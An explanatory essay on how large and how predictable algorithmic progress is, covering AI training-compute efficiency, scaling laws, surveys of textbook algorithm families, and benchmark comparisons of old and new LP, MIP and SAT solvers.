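# Algorithmic progress as a source of computing speedup: how large it is, how predictable, and why it is hard to bound

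## What algorithmic progress is and how it is converted into computing speedup

Algorithmic progress is a reduction in the computation needed to reach a fixed result, through a better algorithm (a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem) rather than a better machine. For example, a program that searches an alphabetical list of a million names by checking every entry in turn may need 1,000,000 steps. A program that opens the list in the middle, discards the half that cannot contain the name and repeats this on the rest needs about 20, because halving a million twenty times leaves a single entry. Switching to the second program gives the same speedup as a computer 50,000 times faster. Researchers have likewise expressed better methods as multiples of computing power for programs that solve optimization problems, play chess, recognize images and predict text.

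### Running time and problem size

Computer scientists define a program's running time as the number of steps it takes, expressed as a function of the problem size, n. Checking every entry in a list takes up to n steps. Repeated halving takes about log₂ n, the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1. The advantage of halving grows with the list, so a quoted speedup means little without the problem size. Halving is faster by a factor of 100 for a thousand names, 50,000 for a million and more than 30 million for a billion.

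Counting steps ignores how long each step takes, which computer scientists treat as a constant factor. If one halving step took five times as long as one check, halving would still be 10,000 times faster on a million names, but it would be slower on ten names, because four halving steps would take as long as 20 checks. Constant factors cannot change which algorithm is faster once the problem is large enough. They still matter in practice, because a programmer can often make a program several times faster by rewriting it without changing the underlying algorithm.

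This scheme is hard to apply to machine learning. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) start with the example of sorting. To sort n items, quicksort takes on the order of n log n steps on average, while many other methods take on the order of n². For a million items, that is about 20 million steps compared with a trillion. But a sorted list is either right or wrong, while a neural network, the kind of program behind current AI, gives approximate answers, and there is no clear measure of how hard it is to recognize the animals in a set of photographs. Hernandez and Brown, both then at OpenAI, fixed a level of performance and measured how much computation each year's methods needed to reach it.

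### Training compute, scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

The unit for that count is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as the addition or multiplication of two numbers. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them using examples. Training compute is the total number of FLOP this takes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND for the training compute C of a language model, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

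Language model training begins with pre-training, a general stage in which the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Later stages, called post-training, shape its behavior and reasoning. Most measurements of progress reflect pre-training, because developers publish little about the computation they use in post-training.

A scaling law is a fitted curve that gives a model's error as a function of its training compute, size or data. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues begin with this one:

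L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The other two terms are errors that come from having a finite model and a finite text, and they shrink as N and D grow. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) derive a training compute proportional to 1/(L − E)⁶·⁵, using one published set of constants and the best split between model size and data. With this formula, halving the removable part of the loss takes about 90 times the compute. Small improvements in method are therefore equivalent to large multiples of compute. On this curve, a new technique that cuts the removable loss by 10% lowers the loss as much as doubling the compute would.

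In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) call such a multiple the compute-equivalent gain and calculate it as follows.

1. Measure the performance of a model trained by the old method with compute C, as efficiently as that method allows.
2. Measure the performance of a model that has the same compute C and also the new technique.
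3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to match the improved performance.
4. Divide C′ by C.

In their illustration, the improved model does as well on one test as an unimproved model trained with five times the compute, so the gain on that test is 5. A model that learns to use a calculator gets better at arithmetic and perhaps at little else, while extra training compute tends to help across many tasks.

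Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain over a stated older method. Hernandez and Brown started with an earlier estimate that the compute used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. They multiplied it by a 25-fold efficiency gain over the same years to estimate that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They call this part of their paper speculative. The factor of 25 comes from a single image-recognition task, but the largest runs included systems that played Go and other games.

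### Two readings of one gain

A gain can mean the same result for less computation or a better result for the same computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get both from one equation. They place language models on a single capability scale built from 38 tests and write

capability = k ln F + b

where F is training compute, k fixes how much capability a given multiplication of compute buys, and b stands for the quality of the method. Suppose b rises by Δb while k stays the same. A developer can hold compute constant and gain Δb in capability, or hold capability constant and divide the compute by exp(Δb/k). Their central values are 0.297 a year for Δb and 0.168 for k, which means either 0.3 units more capability each year or about 6 times less compute. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 stand about one unit apart on this scale.

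The two readings agree only while the curves for the old and new methods run parallel, and for the sorted list they do not. With the list fixed at a million names, halving cuts the number of steps by a factor of 50,000. With the budget fixed at a million steps, checking can handle a million names, while halving can handle 2 to the power of a million, a number with some 300,000 digits. The essay *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* raises the same issue for AI. The extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 results may differ from the compute that 2024 methods save in matching 2020 results, although people often treat the two as one number.

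Some gains in language models appear to grow with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues define the gain as a function f(C) of training compute C, where training with the new method on C/f(C) matches training with the old method on C. A single multiplier is the value of that function at one amount of compute. It also depends on the reference algorithm, which is the older method used for comparison. For example, a factor of 100 over the methods of 2012 is not enough to work out the gain over last year's methods.

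The comparison loses its ordinary meaning when a new method reaches results that the old one could not reach with any practical amount of computing. A computer that checks a billion names a second would need more than 30 years to search a list of 10¹⁸ names, while halving needs 60 steps. The ratio is a 17-digit number, but halving doesn't save anyone 30 years of computing, because no one would have started the slower search. Hernandez and Brown judge that scaling up DQN, an early system that learned to play video games, could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more to reach the level of AlphaGo, the Go program. No one ran that experiment, so measured trends don't include the gain, and Hernandez and Brown conclude that measured savings probably understate progress. If adding compute stops improving the old method before it matches the new one, the gain has no finite value.

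Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also makes the readings diverge. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, discusses it in an essay in its Gradient Updates newsletter. The small language model DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of the larger BERT while using 3% of its training compute, or about 33 times less. But a developer whose largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP cannot use distillation to surpass what that run produced. Distillation contributes to catch-up progress, the fall in the computation needed to repeat what another model has already reached, but adds much less to frontier progress, the improvement of the best methods available for reaching something new.

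### Yearly factors and halving times

Some authors report how many times less computation a result needs each year. Others report the halving time, the time in which the computation needed for a fixed result falls by half. If the requirement falls by a factor g every year, then after t years it has fallen by gᵗ, and it has halved when gᵗ = 2. In months,

halving time = 12 ln 2 / ln g

and in the other direction g = 2^(12/h), where h is the halving time in months.

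| Yearly factor | Halving time (months) | Total gain over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 20.5 | 7.6 |
| 2 | 12.0 | 32 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 243 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 100,000 |
| 60 | 2.0 | 778 million |

Differences between estimates look larger when they are expressed as yearly factors than as halving times. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three published figures for language models: a halving time of 8 months, a factor of about 4 a year and a factor of about 3 a year. Converted to halving times, they are 8, 6 and 7½ months, which are close together.

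The formula assumes a steady rate, so it is misleading over short intervals. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI's Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed similarly with around a fifth of the training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues point out that a careless calculation would turn this into an efficiency gain of 5¹², or about 244 million, times per year.

### Hardware gains and double counting

Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, because better hardware performs more operations and a better algorithm achieves more with each one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, estimates that AI chip performance per dollar has grown by a factor of 1.49 a year since 2023. If algorithms also improved by a factor of 3 a year, the effective compute a dollar buys would grow by a factor of about 4.5 a year (1.49 × 3).

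Multiplying the algorithmic gain by the hardware gain overstates the total if the algorithmic figure already includes better hardware. Suppose an analyst sees the dollar cost of reaching a fixed result fall 4.5 times in a year, attributes the whole fall to algorithms, and then multiplies by 1.49 for better chips. The result, 6.7, counts the chips twice, and after five years the same error would overstate the combined gain more than sevenfold. Hernandez and Brown report that, for one level of image-recognition performance, the number of FLOP needed for training had fallen 10 times, while entries in a public contest had cut the dollar cost 184 times, from $2,323 to $12.60. The dollar figure reflects faster chips, cheaper cloud services and programs that leave less of the chip idle, as well as better algorithms.

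Speedups from low-precision arithmetic depend on both hardware and algorithms. Chips compute faster when numbers have fewer digits, but only methods that tolerate the rounding can use the extra speed. An analyst may count the gain as hardware progress or as algorithmic progress, but not both. Hernandez and Brown left it out of their algorithmic count, along with gains from better use of the chip.

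Gains from different algorithmic improvements do not always multiply either. Two techniques that save a factor of 2 and a factor of 3 on their own may save less than a factor of 6 together if they partly fix the same weakness.

### What belongs in the count

In AI, an algorithm is harder to separate from the program that carries it out than it is for a sorted list. Gundlach and colleagues use "algorithm" for the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, and the way a developer divides compute between a larger model and more text. Counting FLOP misses some improvements in implementation. For example, FlashAttention, a way of organizing one of the main calculations in a language model, cuts running time and energy use without reducing the number of operations. Other changes make training less likely to fail, which saves money on abandoned runs but barely changes the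 cost of a successful one.

Training data is the largest disputed item. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists compute, algorithms and data as separate inputs. Many statistical estimates cannot separate algorithms from data, because they compare models from different years, subtract the effect of compute and label the remainder algorithmic progress. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) objects to that label, arguing that much of the remainder comes from better training text. Epoch AI's essay accepts much of this argument and prefers the term "software progress".

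Algorithmic progress is the part of software progress that comes from better methods. Software progress also includes gains from code and training data, and it is the right term for any estimate that doesn't separate these sources. The two may develop differently in future, since a developer can copy a published method for free but has to collect, buy or generate good data.

### Size, predictability and limits

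Estimates of the yearly gain for language models differ widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2 to 6 times a year, based on a 2024 study, while Epoch AI's essay gives a best guess of 10 for software progress, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Compounded over three years, that interval becomes 8 to 125,000. It is also unclear whether the gains arrive steadily enough to extrapolate, or in rare jumps that a smooth trend line hides. The gains may also run out. For the sorted list, mathematicians can prove that no program that works by comparing names can guarantee an answer in fewer than about 20 steps, so nobody will improve much on halving, but no one has proved a similarly tight limit for training a language model.

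Forecasts of AI depend on how fast software improves and on whether that improvement requires ever larger training runs. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. Effective compute therefore grows 15-fold a year if software progress is 3-fold, and 50-fold if it is 10-fold. Shortages of chips or electric power could stop the growth in physical compute. Software progress would then continue if it is independent of scale, but slow down if it depends on larger training runs.

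The rate of catch-up progress determines how long only a few developers can afford a given capability. If the compute required falls by a factor of 10 a year, a result that only the richest developers can afford today will take a hundredth of the compute in two years, compared with a quarter if it falls by a factor of 2 a year. The same applies to dangerous capabilities. Epoch AI's essay gives the example of a model good enough to help novices develop biological weapons. Before long, those novices might be able to train such a model themselves. The essay also considers the possibility that AI systems will do the research that improves AI software. Whether that would set off a rapid feedback loop depends on how much progress additional research effort can produce, and on how much past progress came from research effort.

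## Surveys across many kinds of algorithm

Claims about the pace of algorithmic progress often rest on one favorable example. In 2010 the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology wrote that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. Its evidence came from a single field, linear optimization. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined how widely the claim holds across algorithms.

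### From textbooks to families of algorithms

Sherry and Thompson picked the 11 subjects that overlapped most in the courses of 20 leading computer science departments. For each subject, they took one widely used textbook per decade since the 1960s. This gave 57 textbooks, since some subjects, such as bioinformatics, had none in the early decades. For each problem discussed in the textbooks, they grouped the algorithms that solve it into a family. Merge sort and bubble sort, for example, are two of the 18 algorithms in the "comparison sorting" family. They traced later improvements through more than 1,137 research papers and dropped problems that exist only as exercises for students. This left 113 families with about eight algorithms each.

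Sherry and Thompson count an algorithm as an improvement only if it lowers the worst-case running time, ignoring constant factors. By this count, the average family had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. To measure the speedup from an improvement, they divide the number of steps the old algorithm needs at problem size n by the number the new one needs. They then convert this ratio into a yearly rate and compare it with the growth of SPECInt, a benchmark of processor speed, between 1978 and 2017.

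| Problem size | Median improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Just under half of the families show little or no improvement, even on large problems, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. Most of the early algorithms in this second group took exponential time, meaning that each item added to the input multiplies the number of steps, and later ones avoided this. The median family improves faster than hardware only at a problem size of about a trillion. The council's claim is therefore true of a large minority of problems, and the size of that minority depends on the size of the input.

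### One family at two input sizes

The maximum-subarray problem is to find the run of neighboring entries with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. In the list 3, −5, 4, −1, 6, −8, 2, the answer is 4, −1, 6, with a sum of 9. The obvious program adds up the numbers between every possible starting point and end point, which takes on the order of n³ steps for a list of n numbers. The best program goes through the list only once, which takes on the order of n steps. It keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it becomes negative, and records the highest total so far. For this list the running total is 3, 0, 4, 3, 9, 1, 3, and the highest value is 9.

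Going from n³ to n divides the number of steps by n², which is a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. In *Algorithm Design Techniques*, a magazine column, Bentley (1984) timed both programs on the same computer and extrapolated to larger inputs. For a thousand numbers, the slow program takes 56 minutes and the fast one 0.033 seconds, a ratio of about 100,000. For a million numbers, the times are 108,000 years and 33 seconds, a ratio of about 100 billion. Both ratios are about a tenth of n² because the fast program's constant factor is roughly ten times larger.

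A yearly rate for this family is even harder to interpret. Sherry and Thompson date the first algorithm to 1977 and the linear one to 1982. Spread over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the gain in steps comes to 39% a year for a list of a thousand numbers and 93% a year for a million. But the whole gain came by 1982, and no later algorithm could add to it, because any correct program has to read the whole list. The 1982 date is also doubtful, because Bentley recounts that the statistician Jay Kadane found the linear algorithm within a minute of hearing about the problem at a seminar, a few days after Bentley had learned of it.

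Most families improve in such rare, large jumps, while hardware improved smoothly for decades. The jumps have also become less common. Liu (2021), in *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds*, reports that a third of known families improved in the 1970s but only 7% in the 2010s. One reason is that many families have little room left to improve. For 64% of families, Liu found a lower bound (a proof that no algorithm can take fewer than a stated number of steps) that matches the best known algorithm up to a constant factor, although some of these proofs depend on unproven conjectures.

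### Grace's six domains

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines measured performance rather than published running times. It covers logical satisfiability problems, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. Grace focused on areas where improvement is easy to measure and called the report "a collection of first glances". She estimated software's contribution by subtracting a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from overall progress.

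Grace concluded that gains from algorithms had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware. Since the two kinds of gain multiply, the percentage is best read as comparing orders of magnitude. If faster machines sped up a task 100-fold, better algorithms sped it up by a further factor of 10 to 100. Not all six domains support this range. Grace could not tell how much of the progress in factoring came from hardware, and her machine learning data mostly track accuracy, which does not convert directly into a multiple of computing power. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a summary by a group that studies the future of AI, repeats the range "with low confidence".

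Grace also found that improvements tend to be incremental and fairly smooth on the scale of years. This is compatible with the jumps that Sherry and Thompson found, because the developers of a chess program can make many small changes every year, including changes to constant factors, and a rating or contest result averages over many games or test problems. In the satisfiability contests, performance on individual problems improved much less evenly than total performance.

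Her physics data come from a 2004 report for the US Department of Energy. In simulations of magnetic fusion, hardware and other improvements contributed about equally to the growth in effective speed. For model spin systems, which physicists use to study magnetism, faster computers alone would have increased performance by three orders of magnitude between 1970 and 1995. Better theory and algorithms added another seven orders of magnitude, which is more than twice the hardware contribution and well outside Grace's overall range. She warns that the report was apparently meant to encourage support for such simulations, so its examples were probably chosen to show progress.

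An older case also favors algorithms. Bentley reproduces a history, mostly from a 1983 textbook by John Rice, of methods for solving a type of equation that arises in simulating oil wells, nuclear reactors and airfoils. On a grid with N points along each side, the 1945 method needed N⁷ operations and the 1978 method needed 60N³. For N = 64, which Bentley calls typical, the reduction is about 280,000-fold. Rice argued that algorithms had contributed more than hardware between 1945 and 1970. But Bentley was choosing examples in which algorithm design techniques had, in his words, "proved their worth".

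Grace expected this kind of selection to affect her findings. People keep records and write histories for problems known for progress, so she advises treating many such estimates as optimistic and trusting contests planned in advance more than retrospective accounts. This advice fits her own data, in which satisfiability solvers improved by 5 to 15% a year in contests and significantly faster on problems that people picked afterwards.

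The textbook survey allows a rough check of Grace's range, because Sherry and Thompson did not choose families for their rate of progress. Hardware must have improved by more than 28% a year, since the median family improved by that much at a problem size of one billion and still lagged behind hardware. Comparing growth rates on a logarithmic scale, the median family therefore progressed at less than 57% of the pace of hardware on problems of size one million, and at less than 24% on problems of size one thousand. Grace's range is too high for the typical textbook problem at size one thousand and borderline at best at one million, though it fits better for very large inputs. Textbooks may also be a biased sample, since textbook writers have reason to prefer problems with a good solution to teach.

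### What published running times leave out

Dropping constant factors would exaggerate progress if newer algorithms usually had larger ones. Sherry and Thompson found that only 11% of the papers in their database report the number of steps in full, so they reconstructed the counts from descriptions of the programs where they could. For the 65% of families in which this worked, including the constants barely changed the measured improvement. Matrix multiplication is an important exception they note, because the methods that are fastest in theory have such large constants that, to their knowledge, no one has implemented them.

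Constants can still decide which algorithm is better at a particular size. In Rice's history, a method from 1970 needs 8N³ log₂ N operations, which is 48N³ when N is 64. The theoretically better method of 1978 needs 60N³, so it is slower on that typical grid and faster only above about 181 points a side. Bentley ran a more extreme test, with the cubic maximum-subarray program on a Cray-1 supercomputer and the linear one on a TRS-80, a cheap microcomputer. The constant was 6.5 million times smaller on the supercomputer, which was faster for lists of up to about 2,500 numbers. For a million numbers, the supercomputer would need 95 years and the microcomputer 5.4 hours.

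Worst-case running times can also understate progress on the inputs people actually have. Sherry and Thompson used them because papers report them most often and they require no assumptions about the inputs. By this measure quicksort is no improvement on the slow sorting methods, since it too can take on the order of n² steps on an unlucky list. The understatement is more serious for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Every known exact algorithm for it takes at least exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson count a move from one exponential algorithm to another as no effective improvement. They remark that such problems are often infeasible with even 100 items. But *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have solved one instance with 85,900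 stops exactly, using 136 CPU-years and analysis tailored to that instance. Much of the progress in optimization and satisfiability solvers also shows up only when someone times them on real problems.

Sherry and Thompson also exclude algorithms that give approximate answers. Li and colleagues surveyed these for 118 problems, a slightly enlarged version of the same list, and found that approximation had brought significant gains for only about a fifth of them. Those gains can be enormous. For example, an algorithm that takes on the order of n³ steps can find a round trip at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest one. Li and colleagues take the small share as a reason to doubt that neural networks will find good approximations for every kind of problem. But their survey covers algorithms with a proven limit on the error. A neural network that recognizes animals is useful without such a guarantee,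 so the survey is weak evidence about how much the training of such networks could improve.

Memory use is a further omission. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that in nearly 80% of the 118 families, the amount of working memory needed had never fallen by more than a constant factor. This matters because a processor can spend more time waiting for data than calculating. In 17% of the families, programmers now have to choose between a faster algorithm and one that needs less memory.

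The largest omission for a working programmer may be implementation. In *There's plenty of room at the Top*, Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue that, as chipmakers run out of ways to shrink transistors, performance gains will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. They expect these gains to be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic". To show what software alone can contribute, they use a program that multiplies two square matrices (tables of numbers). Schardl (2023), a co-author, gives these times from an MIT course for matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, all on the same machine.

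| Version of the program | Running time (seconds) | Total speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,042 | 1 |
| Java | 2,387 | 9 |
| C | 1,156 | 18 |
| Loops in a better order | 178 | 118 |
| Compiler optimization turned on | 55 | 385 |
| Loops run in parallel | 3.04 | 6,921 |
| Work divided into smaller blocks, in parallel | 1.30 | 16,197 |
| Compiler uses instructions that handle several numbers at once | 0.70 | 30,272 |
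| Programmer chooses those instructions by hand | 0.39 | 53,292 |

Every version performs the same 137 billion multiplications and additions, so counting steps or FLOP would show no progress. The better loop order, for instance, is 6.5 times faster only because the processor reads numbers that are next to each other in memory. Programs commonly have room for such speedups because programmers give up speed for other things they value. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Leiserson, 2018) lists reliability, clarity and ease of testing among them.

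The factor of 53,292 depends heavily on the slow starting point. The final version is about 3,000 times faster than the plain C program but hardly faster than Intel's professional library, which takes 0.41 seconds according to a later set of course slides by FastCode (2024). Anyone who already uses the library therefore has nearly the whole gain. The final version also runs at 42% of the machine's theoretical peak, so further rewriting could speed it up by a factor of 2.4 at most, unless someone finds a way to multiply the matrices with fewer operations.

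## Old and new solvers on the same computer

The cleanest way to measure how much software has improved is to run an old program and a current one on the same machine and the same problems, so that any difference in running time comes from the software. Solvers, which are general programs for optimization and logic problems, suit this test well because their developers release numbered versions and researchers keep collections of real problems for testing.

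These comparisons cover three types of problem. Linear programming (LP) means choosing quantities to maximize or minimize a weighted sum, such as total cost, while keeping other weighted sums within limits, such as the capacity of a factory. Mixed-integer programming (MIP) also requires some of the quantities to be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Boolean satisfiability (SAT) means determining whether some choice of true or false for each variable makes a logical formula true.

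### How solvers became faster

The limits in a linear program enclose a region with flat faces, and if a best solution exists, there is usually one at a corner. The simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig proposed in 1947, moves from corner to corner, improving the objective as it goes. A later variant, the dual simplex algorithm, starts from a point that is at least as good as any permitted solution but breaks some of the limits, and then repairs the violations. Bixby (2009), a founder of the commercial solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, describes a planning model whose solution time fell from more than 40 hours with the original simplex algorithm in 1988 to 18 minutes with the dual version in 1994. By 2004 it had fallen only to 12 minutes.

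A MIP solver begins its search by ignoring the whole-number requirement and solving the linear program that remains. If the solution has x = 3.5, the solver creates one subproblem with x ≤ 3 and another with x ≥ 4, and repeats the process on each. It discards any subproblem that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far. Branching rules choose which variable to split. Cutting planes are extra limits that exclude fractional solutions but no whole-number ones. Presolve simplifies the problem before the search starts, for example by removing variables that make no difference.

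*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2015) gives a small example that branching alone cannot solve. It amounts to maximizing x + y when 2x + 2y ≤ 1 and both variables are whole numbers, positive or negative. If fractions are allowed, the maximum is ½. However often the solver splits the range of x or y, some subproblem still has a fractional solution with a sum of ½, so the search never ends. But dividing both sides of the constraint by 2 gives x + y ≤ ½, and since x + y must be a whole number, it can be at most 0. A solver that makes this simplification finishes at once. A customer's model with only 51 variables had a similar flaw, and after 1.4 days and 32 million subproblems the solver had not improved on its initial solution.

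A SAT solver sets variables one at a time, works out the consequences and backs up when it reaches a contradiction. Solvers with clause learning, which became the dominant method in the late 1990s, also record the cause of each contradiction. If setting a to true and b to false is enough to cause one, the solver adds the rule "a is false or b is true" and never tries that combination again. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran demonstration programs by the computer scientist Donald Knuth on 200 problems. On a 2019 machine, his basic backtracking program solved 4 and his clause-learning program solved 98. When another program simplified the problems first, the counts rose to 45 and 104.

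A faster solver can have a weaker theoretical guarantee. The ellipsoid method for linear programs is guaranteed to run in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem size. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation has performed satisfactorily in practice, while the dual simplex algorithm, which lacks the guarantee, has produced astonishing results. Replacing the ellipsoid method with the dual simplex algorithm would count as a step backward by worst-case running time, the measure used in Sherry and Thompson's textbook survey.

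### The 43-million-fold speedup

The best-known figure for solver progress comes from a 2010 report by the US president's science advisers, in a passage Cook quotes on his blog. They credit Martin Grötschel, an expert in optimization, with observing that one production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 but took about a minute by 2003, a speedup of 43 million times. The advisers attribute a factor of roughly 1,000 to faster processors and 43,000 to better algorithms. The New York Times took up their argument in March 2011 and quoted Ed Lazowska, co-chair of the working group, saying that algorithms had made even the exponential gains of hardware "look trivial" (UW CSE, *Software Progress Beats Moore's Law*, 2011).

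The source appears to be a single test by Bixby. In a later lecture on linear programming, Grötschel acknowledges taking much of his information and some of his slides from Bixby. The test model has 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. In November 2002, Bixby started the 1988 version of CPLEX on a 2.0 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same type of machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version took 59.1 seconds, about 43,500 times faster than the 1988 version. All three versions used Dantzig's original simplex algorithm, so the speedup came from implementing it better.

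The 82 years, which no one measured, is probably an extrapolation to a 1988 computer assumed to be 1,000 times slower, since 29.8 days multiplied by 1,000 is about 82 years. If so, the 43 million is the product of a measured algorithmic factor and a round estimate of the hardware factor.

Grace thought it very likely that someone had chosen this example to show a large speedup, and Bixby's averages support her. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) reports that better algorithms made CPLEX 3,300 times faster on average at solving linear programs between 1988 and 2004, a thirteenth of the gain on the production-planning model. Machines became 1,600 times faster in the same period. Algorithms therefore contributed a factor of about 1.66 a year and machines about 1.59, close to an even split.

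This progress was also hard to foresee. Bixby recalls that in the mid-1980s people thought linear programming software was about as good as it could get. The large gains followed soon afterwards, but between 2004 and 2012 he saw essentially no improvement in the standard algorithms.

### Averages for mixed-integer programming

In late 2007 Bixby ran twelve versions of CPLEX, released between 1991 and 2007, on identical machines. He used 1,892 real-world MIP models and stopped each run after 30,000 seconds, or a little over eight hours. For each pair of consecutive versions, he took the models that at least one of them had solved and averaged the ratios of the two versions' running times. Multiplying these averages gave a total speedup of more than 29,000 times.

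The largest step, a factor of more than 10, came in 1998. Bixby attributes it to about thirty years of published research that commercial developers had barely used until then. A solver can therefore become faster long after the research behind the improvement was published.

By 2015 Bixby had multiplied his earlier total by 38.6 to account for successive versions of Gurobi, whose first version performed about as well as the 2007 CPLEX. This brought the total speedup since 1991 to a factor of more than 1.1 million, or a factor of 1.8 a year. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a factor of 780,000 for the same period. The two totals differ by about the factor gained in the newest Gurobi version on Bixby's list.

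*Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) reports that Andrea Lodi compared the 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX directly on 1,734 MIP models. Using the same time limit as Bixby, he found an average speedup of 67.9, compared with Bixby's 29,000. Both averages are geometric means, the nth root of the product of n ratios.

The two methods can give different results. Suppose three versions of a solver attempt two problems with a time limit of 1,000 seconds.

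| Problem | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| B | unfinished | unfinished | 10 seconds |

From version 1 to version 2, the gain is 100, measured on problem A alone because neither version solves B. From version 2 to version 3, the gain is 1 on A and at least 100 on B, with a geometric mean of 10. Multiplying the two steps gives a total gain of 1,000. Comparing versions 1 and 3 directly gives 100 on both problems, so the average is 100. The chained figure would be right if version 1 needed 100,000 seconds for problem B, but its run was stopped too early to tell.

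Lodi's figure is probably too low, because whenever the old version ran out of time, the comparison counted it as having finished at the limit. The 1991 version solved only 15% of a slightly larger set of models within the limit, compared with 67% for the 2007 version. Hernandez and Brown call Bixby's estimate conservative for the same reason. Each step in his chain is conservative, but the changing set of models can raise the product of the steps. Hernandez and Brown also note that Bixby headed Gurobi and had an incentive to show large gains.

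### Two decades of solvers from several companies

Koch and colleagues compared solvers from around 2001 with solvers from around 2020. For each problem they took the fastest old program and the fastest new one, since the best choice varies from problem to problem. To measure the hardware speedup separately, they ran old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. The new machine was about 20 times faster on average, but the speedup ranged from about 15 to more than 45 times, and it halved when other work kept the processor busy.

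| Type of problem | Faster hardware | Better algorithms | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 | 9 | 180 |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20 | 50 | 1,000 |

The factor of 50 corresponds to 1.22 times a year, far below Bixby's 1.8 times a year. The comparison starts after the jump of 1998 and covers only the 105 MIP problems, out of 339, that both the old and the new solvers finished within 24 hours. In one standard collection of 240 problems, the old solvers failed to solve 149 within 24 hours on a modern computer. The new solvers took an average of 104 seconds on those problems. Dividing 24 hours by 104 seconds gives 830, but Koch and colleagues reject this as a speedup because no one knows how long the old solvers would have needed.

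Two features of the study favor the new solvers. The new solvers' developers had tuned them on the public problem collections, and the new solvers could use up to eight processor threads, while most of the old ones could use only one. The speedup factors attributed to better algorithms therefore include some benefit from parallel hardware.

### Averages, time limits and unfinished problems

The choice of average matters even when the running times are not in dispute. Suppose an old and a new solver attempt four problems.

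| Problem | Old solver (seconds) | New solver (seconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| B | 200 | 10 | 20 |
| C | 2,000 | 10 | 200 |
| D | never finishes | 10 | unknown |

The total running time for A, B and C falls from 4,200 to 1,020 seconds, a factor of about 4. The arithmetic mean of the three speedups is 74, and the geometric mean is 20. Solver studies usually report the geometric mean, because a single extreme ratio affects it less.

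To include D, an analyst has to assign the old solver a time. With a limit of one hour, D counts as 3,600 seconds and the geometric mean for all four problems is 41. With a limit of 24 hours, it is 91. Some analysts also count an unfinished problem as ten times the limit, which raises the 24-hour result to 162, so the same two programs have now produced factors from 4 to 162.

Koch and colleagues made this calculation for their standard collection of 240 MIP problems.

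| Time limit | No penalty | Unfinished counts as 10 times the limit | Unfinished counts as 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 37 | 226 | 1,374 |
| 24 hours | 335 | 1,647 | 8,125 |

They therefore report the factor of 50 for problems that both generations solve and, separately, the share of problems that only the new solvers can solve. These two figures are more informative than any entry in the table, because a reader can't tell from a single number whether a new solver is faster on everything or succeeds on problems its predecessor could not finish.

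Leaving out easy problems also raises the average. A study reviewed by Koch and colleagues compared CPLEX versions from 1997 and 2002. The mean speedup was about 12 times across 758 MIP problems, but 528 times across those that took the older version more than 27 hours. Some of the difference may be luck, because reordering a problem's constraints can greatly change a solver's running time. Problems chosen because the old version was slow will therefore include some on which it was slow by chance.

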